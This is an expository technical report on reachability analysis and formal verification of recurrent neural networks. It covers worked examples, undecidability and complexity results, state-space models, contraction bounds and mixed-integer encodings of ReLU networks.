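# Reachability analysis for recurrent neural networks, and why its methods are hard to compare

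## What does it mean to reach a state of a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used such networks to recognise speech, process text, predict time series and control machines. Reachability analysis checks whether a network that starts in a given state and receives inputs from a given set can ever arrive at a certain state or produce a certain output. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) seek a formal guarantee about whether a system ever gets into what is typically "an unwanted state, or a bug".

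Computer scientists have long asked whether programs and concurrent systems can reach a given state, and control engineers ask the same about physical systems. RNNs are hard to analyze this way because their hidden states consist of real numbers, so there is no finite list of states to search. The rule that leads from one state to the next also comes from training, so there is no designer's plan to reason from.

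### The network and its hidden state

In its simplest form, often called the Elman network, an RNN consists of two equations:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad y_t = g(V h_t + c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that step, and $y_t$ is the output. Training fixes the matrices $W$, $U$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$, which are the same at every step. The activation functions $f$ and $g$ usually act on each entry of a vector separately. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests viewing the network as an automaton with infinitely many states, where the hidden vectors are the states, the inputs are the letters, and the first equation is the transition rule.

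Two activation functions matter most in this report. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps every number to one between −1 and 1, so each entry of a tanh network's hidden state stays in that range whatever inputs the network receives. The entries of a ReLU network's hidden state have no fixed upper limit, and with a recurrent weight above 1 they can grow at every step. But ReLU consists of two linear pieces, each of which linear arithmetic handles exactly, so most exact methods for RNNs are restricted to ReLU.

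Many practical networks use more elaborate cells. A long short-term memory (LSTM) cell keeps a second vector alongside the hidden state and uses gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, to control how much old content is kept and how much new content is added. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no second vector and uses fewer gates, so it has fewer parameters.

Authors use "hidden state" to mean different things. Most store the value after the activation function, $h$. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues trained networks that store the value before it, $s$, with the update $s_{t+1} = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_t) + U x_t + b$. Both forms can compute the same outputs, but $s$ may have negative entries where $h$ cannot, so a set of reachable hidden states computed for one form is wrong for the other.

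### Forward reachable sets and unsafe sets

Suppose that the input at step $t$ may be any member of a set $X_t$. The forward reachable set $H_t$ contains every hidden state that the network can have after step $t$. It begins with the allowed starting states $H_0$ (very often just the zero vector) and follows a recursion:

$$H_t = \{\, f(W h + U x + b) \;:\; h \in H_{t-1},\ x \in X_t \,\}$$

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) write the same thing for ReLU networks as an operation on whole sets, $H_t = \mathrm{ReLU}((W H_{t-1} + b) \oplus U X_t)$, where $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one member from the left set and one from the right. Passing $H_t$ through the output equation gives the reachable outputs at step $t$.

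The recursion assumes that the input at one step does not restrict the input at another, which is not always true. For example, one property that Zhang and colleagues wish to check concerns every input sequence whose average exceeds a threshold. Such a sequence can have a low value at step 7 only if the values at other steps are high enough to keep the average above the threshold. A separate set for each step cannot represent this dependence, so an analysis that uses such sets will include sequences that the property excludes.

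The unsafe set $B$ contains the states or outputs that must not occur. Tran and colleagues describe it by linear inequalities on the output, $C y \le d$. The network is safe at step $t$ if the reachable set and the unsafe set share no members. The unsafe set depends on the application. In *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021), the RNN models a physical plant, and its reachable outputs must be consistent with values the plant can take, including for input sequences absent from the training data.

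The state can also belong to something outside the network. Akintunde and colleagues study an RNN that controls an environment, and ask which states the environment can reach. The network receives an observation of the environment and outputs an action, which changes the next observation. The network's inputs are no longer free, because its earlier outputs help produce them, but the question has the same form. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), who write about neural controllers in general, treat safety and reachability as opposites, since safety fails if a bad state is reachable from some initial state.

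### A network with one neuron

A network small enough to work out by hand shows most of what the definitions involve. Let

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\, h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad x_t \in [-1, 1], \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

At the first step the sum inside the ReLU is just $x_1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so $H_1 = [0,\,1]$. At the second step half the old state contributes between 0 and 0.5 and the new input between −1 and 1. The sum ranges from −1 to 1.5, and $H_2 = [0, 1.5]$. The same reasoning gives $H_3 = [0, 1.75]$. In general the lower end stays at 0 and the upper end $m_t$ obeys $m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + 1$ with $m_0 = 0$, which has the solution

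$$m_t = 2(1 - 2^{-t}).$$

| Step | Largest reachable value | Is 1.9 within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1.5 | no |
| 3 | 1.75 | no |
| 4 | 1.875 | no |
| 5 | 1.9375 | yes |
| 6 | 1.96875 | yes |

The claim that the state always stays below 1.9 is true for the first four steps, and a verifier that checks only those steps will prove it. The claim is false at step 5, because four inputs of 1 followed by one of 0.9625 put the neuron at exactly 1.9. The four-step proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover step 5.

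This is the difference between a bounded claim, which covers a fixed number of steps (the horizon), and an unbounded claim, which covers sequences of every length. Choosing a longer horizon does not remove the difference. For any horizon $k$, the value $2(1 - 2^{-(k+1)})$ is unreachable through step $k$ but reachable at step $k+1$. For example, 1.99 first becomes reachable at step 8, and 1.999999 at step 21.

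The neuron never reaches the value 2. Checking finitely many steps can't prove this, but a short argument can. If the state is below 2, half of it is below 1, and adding an input of at most 1 leaves the sum below 2. The starting state is 0, so every later state is also below 2. The numbers from 0 up to but excluding 2 form an invariant, a set that contains the starting state and that no allowed step can leave. Such a set is easy to find for one neuron, but a theorem in Bollig's notes implies that no algorithm can decide every unbounded question for RNNs in general.

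Even the bounded question has more than one version. Akintunde and colleagues use a small formal language with one formula for a condition that holds after exactly $k$ steps, and another for a condition that comes true within $k$ steps while a second condition holds until then. In their example, a cart on a track of length 100 must be at most 10 from the start after 5 steps. The cart could meet that requirement and still have rolled through a forbidden stretch at step 3. This distinction doesn't matter in the one-neuron network, because each reachable set contains the one before it, but that isn't guaranteed for most networks. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, add a third formula, for a condition that holds at every step, with no bound on the number of steps.

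### Working backward from the target

The forward computation starts from the allowed initial states and checks whether a run can enter the unsafe set. The backward reachable set is the set of all starting states from which a run can end in the target, and it is computed by working back from the target.

In the one-neuron network, let the target be all values of 1.9 or more. One step earlier, the state must satisfy $0.5h + x \ge 1.9$ for some allowed $x$. The best choice is $x = 1$, so $h$ must be at least 1.8. Repeating the calculation gives lower bounds of 1.6, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.2 for two, three, four and five steps before the target. Every state of the neuron satisfies the last bound. The start $h_0 = 0$ therefore lies in the backward set for five steps but not in the one for four, in agreement with the table. If the target is instead all values of 2 or more, then $0.5h + 1 \ge 2$ gives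 $h \ge 2$ at every step back, so the backward set never includes 0.

The condition "for some allowed $x$" is right for safety, because one bad input sequence is enough to do harm. To find the states from which the neuron is *bound* to end up at 1.9 or above, the condition must hold for every allowed input, including $x = -1$. Even for a single step, the starting state must then be at least 5.8.

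Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid this choice because they study a closed loop, where the output at one step becomes the input at the next. There are no free inputs, so each starting state has exactly one trajectory. For a target set $\mathcal{T}$, they define the backward reachable set at step $t$ as the set of all $x_1$ whose trajectory has $x_t$ in $\mathcal{T}$. They count the initial state as step 1, so their step $t$ comes after $t - 1$ updates and corresponds to step $t - 1$ in the table above. They say that backward analysis of RNNs is still largely unexplored, although it would help identify input sequences that lead to unwanted behavior.

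### Why testing cannot settle it

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to run the network on many input sequences and record the states it reaches. Every recorded state is reachable, so one run that enters the unsafe set proves the network unsafe. If no run enters it, the network could still be unsafe, because infinitely many sequences remain untested. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give this limitation as the reason for formally verifying neural networks in general.

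Random testing can do badly even on a problem as small as the one-neuron network. If five inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1, the probability that the state ends at 1.9 or above is about 2 in 100 million. The last input must be very close to 1, the one before it nearly as close, and so on back to the first, which must be at least 0.4. A tester who tried a million random sequences of length 5 would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of finding a violation, and would otherwise wrongly believe that the state cannot reach 1.9.

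Nobody would test this neuron at random, because the worst input is obviously 1 at every step. In a network with hundreds of neurons and weights of both signs, the worst sequence is seldom obvious. Testers can use optimisation to search for it, which finds violations far more often than chance does, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* outlines an option between testing and proof, a probabilistic procedure called the scenario approach, for a fixed horizon and a class of bounded input sequences. The result is useful, but it is a statement about probability, so a rare sequence could still cause a violation.

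### Robustness as a reachability question

Much of the work on verifying RNNs concerns a property that at first sight has little to do with reaching a state. Local robustness means that small changes to a given input sequence do not change the network's answer. Bollig explains part of its appeal: nobody can write down a formula for which pictures show a dog, but one can write down that a slightly altered picture should get the same label as the original. The property needs no independent definition of the right answer. (For the same reason a network can be perfectly robust and wrong.)

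The translation into reachability takes two steps. First, the permitted changes become input sets. Tran and colleagues let an attacker shift each input by at most $\epsilon$, so $X_t$ contains everything between $x_t - \epsilon$ and $x_t + \epsilon$. Second, the wrong answers become the unsafe set. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest, so if the original answer is label $i$, the unsafe set contains every output in which another label scores at least as high as $i$. With ten labels, there are nine linear conditions, $y_j \ge y_i$ for each other label $j$, and the network is robust around this sequence if no reachable output satisfies any of them.

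The one-neuron network can also serve as a classifier that answers "high" if the state after two steps is above 0.6 and "low" otherwise. For the inputs 0.8 and 0.4, that state is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8$, so the answer is "high". With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the reachable states run from 0.65 to 0.95, all above 0.6, so the answer is robust. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, they run from 0.5 to 1.1, and the inputs 0.6 and 0.2 change the answer to "low". The answer stops being robust at $\epsilon = 2/15$, or about 0.133. Some verifiers compute this threshold instead of checking one value of $\epsilon$.

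A robustness result holds only around one sequence, so Tran and colleagues average over a collection. If a verifier proves robustness for 20 of 25 sequences, the score is 0.8. Depending on the verifier, the other five may be sequences with a real weakness or sequences on which the method was too coarse to reach a conclusion.

Other properties are not tied to a particular recorded sequence and cover far more inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained RNNs on a task from neuroscience in which a subject watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. The network receives evidence over 110 steps, and its decision counts only if the last few outputs all lie beyond a threshold. One property requires the correct decision whenever every piece of evidence exceeds a certain strength. Another requires that a single strong sample pointing the wrong way not outweigh all the others. Both are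 still reachability questions, with the failed decisions as the unsafe set.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim and returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted or unknown. A refutation normally comes with a counterexample, an input sequence anyone can run through the network to confirm the violation. The verdict is "unknown" if the method stops without an answer or runs out of time. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes a process that ends with a proof, with a counterexample, or at a time limit.

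A verifier is sound if it never declares a false claim proved, and complete if it settles every instance, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. A verifier can be complete for one kind of claim but not another. The procedure of Akintunde and colleagues is complete only for bounded claims, and Hosseini and Lomuscio's method is sound and complete for bounded claims but only sound for unbounded ones.

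Most methods give up completeness for speed by over-approximation, which means computing a simpler set that contains the exact reachable set. If the simpler set avoids the unsafe set, so does the exact set, and the claim is proved. If the simpler set overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may contain only states that the network never reaches, so the test is inconclusive.

Suppose, for example, that a verifier for the one-neuron network rounds each upper bound up to the next tenth. Its bounds for the first four steps are 1, 1.5, 1.8 (rounded up from 1.75) and $0.5 \times 1.8 + 1 = 1.9$. The computed set at step 4 therefore includes 1.9, although the true maximum is 1.875. The state can't reach 1.9 at step 4, but this verifier can't prove that, so it should return "unknown". At step 5 the computed set includes 1.9 again, and this time the state can reach it, but the verifier can't distinguish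 the two cases without a counterexample. It can still prove the weaker claim that the state always stays below 2.1, because its bound rises to 2.0 and stays there.

The labels in the literature do not quite match this. Liu and colleagues let a solver return "violated" when its over-approximated set intersects the unsafe set. If that answer is wrong, they call the solver incomplete, not unsound, so "violated" can mean "not proved". Anyone who counts refutations across several tools needs to know which meaning each tool uses.

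The definition of soundness assumes real numbers, but computers round. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point to the gap between verifiers that are sound in theory and their floating-point implementations. For example, the state of the one-neuron network never reaches 2 in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with an input of 1 at every step, the state rises until its distance from 2 is too small for the number format to represent, and at step 54 the computer rounds it to exactly 2. The program therefore reaches a state that a correct proof about the equations rules out.

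## Can the question be decided at all?

A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer, whatever the instance. Whether reachability for RNNs is decidable depends on the horizon, the activation function, and whether the hidden state holds exact numbers or the rounded numbers a real computer uses. It is undecidable with an unbounded horizon and exact arithmetic, because an RNN can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

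### Running a program inside a network

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a finite control unit reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Their proof is for neurons with the saturated linear activation function $\sigma$, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1.

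The tape is the difficulty, since it has no fixed length and the network has a fixed number of neurons. Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks, which are lists that the machine can change only at the top. To move one cell along the tape, the machine removes ("pops") a symbol from one stack and adds ("pushes") it to the other. One neuron holds a whole stack as a fraction in base 4. If the symbols from the top down are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, each of them 0 or 1, the neuron's value is

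$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2a_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

A symbol 0 thus becomes the digit 1, a symbol 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack has the value 0. Push and pop are then affine maps, which multiply by a constant and add a constant, and saturation takes care of the two tests:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push symbol $a$ | $q \mapsto q/4 + (2a+1)/4$ |
| Pop the top symbol $a$ | $q \mapsto 4q - (2a+1)$ |
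| Read the top symbol | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ |
| Test for a non-empty stack | $\sigma(4q)$ |

Suppose a stack holds a 1 above a 0, so that $q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16$. Pushing a 0 gives $13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64$, which has the base-4 digits 1, 3, 1. Reading the top gives $\sigma(-3/16) = 0$, and popping the 0 gives $4 \times 29/64 - 1 = 13/16$ again.

Binary fractions would not work. A stack with a 1 on top and 0s below it would have almost the same value as one with a 0 on top and many 1s below it, and no neuron with fixed weights could tell them apart for stacks of every height. With only the base-4 digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value between 3/4 and 1. $\sigma$ can then rise from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4.

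The network must also apply an operation only when the control unit calls for it. The natural way is to multiply by a control signal $c$ that is 0 or 1, and an earlier researcher, Pollack, had conjectured that universal networks need such products. Siegelmann and Sontag replace them with large negative terms. This formula pops the symbol $a$ if $c = 1$ and leaves the stack alone if $c = 0$:

$$q_{t+1} = \sigma\big(\sigma(4q_t - 2a + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q_t - c)\big)$$

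When $c = 1$, the second inner term is 0 and the first performs the pop. When $c = 0$, the first inner term is 0 and the second returns $q_t$. The control unit has finitely many states, and researchers had known since McCulloch and Pitts how to build such a unit from simple neurons. By Siegelmann and Sontag's count, 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program supplied as data.

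In one version of the construction, the network has no inputs, and its starting state encodes the program's data. One neuron stays at 0 while the program runs and takes the value 1 when it halts. Whether this neuron ever reaches 1 is a reachability question. An algorithm that could decide it could also decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

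*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the result also holds for ReLU. Two ReLU neurons can replace each saturated one, because $\sigma(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$.

If the program halts, anyone who runs the network long enough will see the neuron switch to 1, so an unsafe network can always be detected. No procedure can do this and also stop with the right answer in every case where the network is safe, meaning the neuron stays at 0 forever.

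Bollig proves undecidability differently, using the network's inputs. He starts from probabilistic automata, finite machines that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter they read. He builds a ReLU network whose hidden state lists the probability of each automaton state. Each letter adds −1 to the neurons for states it cannot lead to, and ReLU then sets those neurons to 0. No algorithm can decide whether some word brings the automaton's acceptance probability to a given threshold, so none can decide whether some input sequence brings the network's output to that threshold. All the hidden values in this network are probabilities, so the question remains undecidable even when the hidden state is confined to numbers between 0 and 1.

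### How little is needed

This result also applies to some small systems. Although one universal network has over a thousand neurons, Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, showed that two dimensions are enough for universal computation. They treat an RNN without inputs as a repeatedly applied piecewise affine map, which divides space into regions, each with its own affine rule for the next point. In one dimension they needed more complicated maps, and whether reachability is decidable for one-dimensional maps with finitely many affine pieces is a long-standing open question.

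This does not make every two-neuron RNN intractable. The theorem limits the map to two dimensions but allows it as many pieces as the construction requires, whereas one layer of two ReLU neurons has at most four.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) studies a case closer to ordinary networks, a feed-forward ReLU controller in a loop with the system it controls. It shows that reachability is undecidable even if that system is trivial, the weights are integers and there is a single starting point. This holds for controllers with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and also for controllers with a single hidden layer of unrestricted width. The single-layer case amounts to an Elman network without inputs. If the loop computes $z_{t+1} = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W z_t + b) + c$, then the values after the ReLU obey $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W V h_t + W c +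 b)$, which is the hidden-state equation of such a network.

These results all concern whole classes of networks, so a question about one network in an undecidable class can still have a provable answer. The one-neuron network with weight 0.5 belongs to such a class, yet a two-line argument settled whether it can reach 2. A sound verifier can still prove many unbounded claims, but it must return "unknown" or run forever on some.

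### A fixed horizon with ReLU

Fixing the horizon makes the question decidable for ReLU networks. Copying the network once per step gives a feed-forward network, in which each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving 0. For any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is an affine map on the inputs that produce that pattern, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any of those inputs reaches the target. There are finitely many patterns, so an algorithm can try them all, although with 100 neurons and 20 steps there are $2^{2000}$, or about $10^{602}$.

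No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and there is good reason to think none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is NP-complete for feed-forward networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently.

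The pattern of active and inactive neurons can serve as a certificate for reachability, since it takes limited space to write down and a linear program can check it. Sälzer and Lange point out that the more obvious certificate, an input that reaches the target, can need unlimited space because its values are real numbers. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends this half of the proof to every piecewise linear activation function.

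For the other half they translate 3SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or $X_3$", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy them all. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. For a negated variable, $1 - x_i$ takes the place of $x_i$. The network adds up these values, and the target requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. Since inputs are real numbers, something must also force them to be 0 or 1. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x) - 0.5$ does so, because it is zero only at those two values, and the target requires it to be zero for each input. The network then reaches the target exactly when the clauses have a solution.

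This network has one hidden layer. An RNN that starts from the zero state and reads a single input is also a network with one hidden layer, so reachability for RNNs is NP-hard even at a horizon of one step. Each further step adds neurons, but the problem is already hard without recurrence.

A reachable bad state always has a short certificate, but no known type of certificate is always short for proving safety, meaning that the bad states are unreachable. Bollig classifies deciding safety as coNP-complete, which means that the complementary problem, deciding whether a bad state is reachable, is NP-complete.

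Results for piecewise affine maps are similar. According to *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2016), deciding whether a system gets from one region to another within a time limit is NP-complete or coNP-complete in two or more dimensions, depending on the version of the question. Deciding whether it gets from one point to another within a time limit is much easier, because running the system is enough to find out.

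### The exponential in tanh and sigmoid

The argument from patterns fails for tanh and for the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which LSTM and GRU cells use for their gates. These functions are curved, so no finite list of affine pieces describes them exactly.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this case to an old question in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. Whether that remains true when the statements may also contain the exponential function has been open since the 1950s. A positive answer would settle the matter for neural networks, since a formula with exponentials can describe each neuron. For example, $y = \tanh(x)$ holds exactly when

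$$(e^x + e^{-x})\,y = e^x - e^{-x}.$$

Isac and colleagues also prove the converse, that a complete verifier for such networks would solve Tarski's problem. For this they need a less common activation function, NLReLU, defined as $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1)$. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma_s^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x) = \ln x,$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the sigmoid. A question about a network can therefore express logarithms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and together these give everything in Tarski's problem. The equivalence thus covers networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For networks with only tanh and sigmoid, Isac and colleagues have just the first direction, so verifying them might be easier than Tarski's problem. They knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations in general.

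Earlier work shows that the problem is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer. This result covers a tanh RNN run for one step but not for two, because unrolling it over two steps gives a network with two hidden layers.

This obstacle goes away if the verifier may count an output within $\epsilon$ of the threshold as reaching it. The problem is then NP-complete again, in the size of the network and of $\epsilon$. This approximation matters little to a designer who leaves a margin around the unsafe set. Smooth activation functions don't obviously make the problem decidable when the horizon is unbounded, since Isac and colleagues also cite results showing that sigmoidal RNNs can simulate Turing machines.

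### What finite precision changes

The Turing machine construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. Each stack symbol takes two binary digits, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so a neuron stored this way can hold 12 symbols. The simulation fails when a stack grows beyond that.

On a real computer, then, an RNN is a finite-state machine. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* credits Korsky with proving this equivalence for ReLU networks with finite precision. If the allowed inputs are the same at every step, a counting argument shows that reachability is decidable. When a run visits the same hidden state twice, cutting out the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter run to the same final state. The shortest run to any reachable state therefore visits no state twice, so it takes fewer steps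 than there are states.

That number is enormous. A hidden state of 100 units with 32 bits each has 3,200 bits, which allows

$$2^{3200} \approx 2 \times 10^{963}$$

different states. No computer could list them, and a horizon of that length is of no more use than an infinite one. The same holds for ordinary software, which also runs on machines with finite memory and is no easier to verify for it. The practical force of the undecidability result is therefore largely intact: finite precision guarantees that an exhaustive search would end, but not within any time that matters.

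Rounding can make the problem harder. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* classifies the bounded-precision version as PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit, and researchers believe it is larger than NP. Even for feed-forward networks, Isac and colleagues report that verification is PSPACE-hard when the network uses quantized numbers and the property refers to their bits, whereas it is NP-complete for the idealised ReLU network.

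### State-space models

State-space models are a current form of recurrent network and an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Each layer updates its hidden state by a linear rule,

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

and applies nonlinear functions only to what it passes on to the next layer. The matrix $A$ is either the same at every step (a time-invariant model) or a diagonal matrix that may depend on the input. One might hope that linear recurrence would make reachability easier.

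Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that for both kinds of model it is undecidable whether some sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet leads the model to accept. Their network checks an alleged record of a program's run for mistakes, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's runs the program itself. The program is for a Minsky machine, which has a finite control unit and two counters and can compute whatever a Turing machine can. One layer adds up the counter changes, a second recovers the previous control state and checks each transition, and a third accumulates the errors. The network accepts a record only if it contains no errors and ends in the halting state, so an acceptable sequence exists exactly when the program halts.

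After $n$ steps a counter is at most $n$, and a number of that size needs only about $\log_2 n$ binary digits. The problem is therefore still undecidable if the precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. It becomes decidable when the precision or the length has a fixed limit, and Alsmann and Lange classify these cases:

| Restriction | Time-invariant | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most $n$, measured against $n$ itself | NP-complete | NP-complete |
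| Length at most $n$, measured against the digits of $n$ | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits per value | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. The first two rows differ only in whether the size of the problem counts the horizon itself or the number of digits needed to write it. A horizon of one million has only seven digits, so a method that takes a million steps is fast relative to the horizon but takes exponential time relative to the number of digits. The result in the third row relies on the loop-cutting argument and on the fact that an algorithm can guess a run symbol by symbol, storing only the current state and a step counter. Six bits are enough for hardness, so coarse quantization does not help in the worst case.

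### Networks that forget

Most of this does not apply to contracting RNNs. A network is contracting if each step brings any two hidden states closer together by at least a fixed factor when both receive the same input. An Elman network is contracting if multiplying any vector by the matrix $W$ scales its length by at most some $\rho < 1$. ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two numbers, so after $k$ steps with the same inputs, two states are at most $\rho^k$ times as far apart as before. By contrast, the pop operation in the Turing machine construction multiplies every difference between two stacks by four.

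Contraction gives a bound for all time. If $M$ is the largest possible length of the vector $Ux + b$, then

$$\|h_t\| \le \rho^t \|h_0\| + \frac{M}{1 - \rho}.$$

In the one-neuron network, $\rho = 0.5$, $M = 1$ and $h_0 = 0$, and the bound is 2, which is exactly right.

A finer argument reduces an unbounded claim to a bounded one, provided that the same inputs are allowed at every step. Any state the network reaches after more than $k$ steps differs by at most $\rho^k D$ from the state it would have reached from $h_0$ by reading only the last $k$ inputs, where $D$ is an upper limit on the distance between $h_0$ and any reachable state. So it is enough to check steps 1 to $k$, then check the reachable set at step $k$ again, enlarged by a margin of $\rho^k D$. For the one-neuron network with $k = 5$, the largest value is 1.9375 and the margin is $2/32 = 0.0625$, so the state never exceeds 2.

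The same calculation gives exactly 2 for every other $k$, so this method can never show that the value 2 is out of reach. The question remains undecided only in cases like this one, where the reachable states come arbitrarily close to the unsafe set without meeting it. If there is a gap between the two sets, some $k$ is large enough to prove safety, and if an unsafe state is reachable, checking longer and longer horizons will find it.

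The required horizon depends on how quickly the network forgets. With $D = 10$ and a margin of 0.01, the horizon is 10 steps for $\rho = 0.5$, 66 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 688 for $\rho = 0.99$.

It is tempting to test for contraction by looking at the eigenvalues of $W$, as one would for a linear system, but with ReLU this can go badly wrong. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

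Both eigenvalues of $W$ are 0, and $W^2 = 0$, so without an activation function every state becomes zero after two steps. With ReLU, the state $(1, 0)$ leads to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2, -1) = (2, 0)$, then to $(4, 0)$, and keeps doubling forever, because ReLU removes the negative value that would have cancelled the growth.

Contraction also limits what a network can do. In Zhang and colleagues' motion task, evidence arrives over 110 steps. In a contracting network with $\rho = 0.9$, the effect of the first sample on the hidden state would shrink to about a hundred-thousandth by the last step. Such a network would be easy to bound for all time, but it could hardly give early evidence the same weight as late evidence.

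## Why does unrolling the network not settle the matter?

Unrolling an RNN means copying it once per time step, which makes fixed-horizon questions decidable for ReLU networks. Researchers had verifiers for feed-forward networks before they had any for recurrent ones, so the obvious plan was to unroll the RNN into a feed-forward network and use an existing verifier. This works for small networks and short horizons, but the computation needed rises steeply with the horizon, and the results don't cover any steps beyond it.

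### One ReLU as four inequalities

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, turned the reachability question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Each ReLU gets one such variable, $\delta$, which is 0 or 1. If $z$ is the weighted sum that enters the neuron and $x$ is its output, the encoding is

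$$x \ge z, \qquad x \le z + M\delta, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x \le M(1-\delta).$$

When $\delta = 0$, the first two inequalities give $x = z$, and the third then requires $z \geq 0$, so the neuron is active. When $\delta = 1$, the last two give $x = 0$, and the first then requires $z \leq 0$. The constant $M$ is large enough that the second inequality adds no restriction when $\delta = 1$ and the fourth adds none when $\delta = 0$.

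If $M$ is too small, the verifier can give wrong answers. In the one-neuron network from the first section, $M = 2$ is enough at every step, but with $M = 1$ the fourth inequality would cap the state at 1, and a verifier would wrongly declare 1.5 unreachable at step 2. An $M$ that is too large keeps the answer correct but slows the solver. The solver starts by letting every $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the target is unreachable. Otherwise the solver picks one $\delta$, tries it at 0 and at 1, and repeats the process on each branch. For a neuron with $z = 0$, whose true output is 0, the relaxed inequalities allow any output up to $M/2$, which is 500 when $M = 1000$. A relaxation this loose seldom proves the target unreachable, so the solver usually has to branch.

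The full query adds inequalities for the allowed inputs and the target outputs. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that the target is reachable exactly when some assignment satisfies all of them. They trained a controller with three hidden layers of 16 units to balance a pole on a cart, and the solver took less than a second to find a situation in which the controller pushes the cart the wrong way. Their hardest control problem had 192 binary variables and took 47 seconds. Another query on the same network had 162 binary variables and took less than half a second, so the number of variables alone does not determine the solving time.

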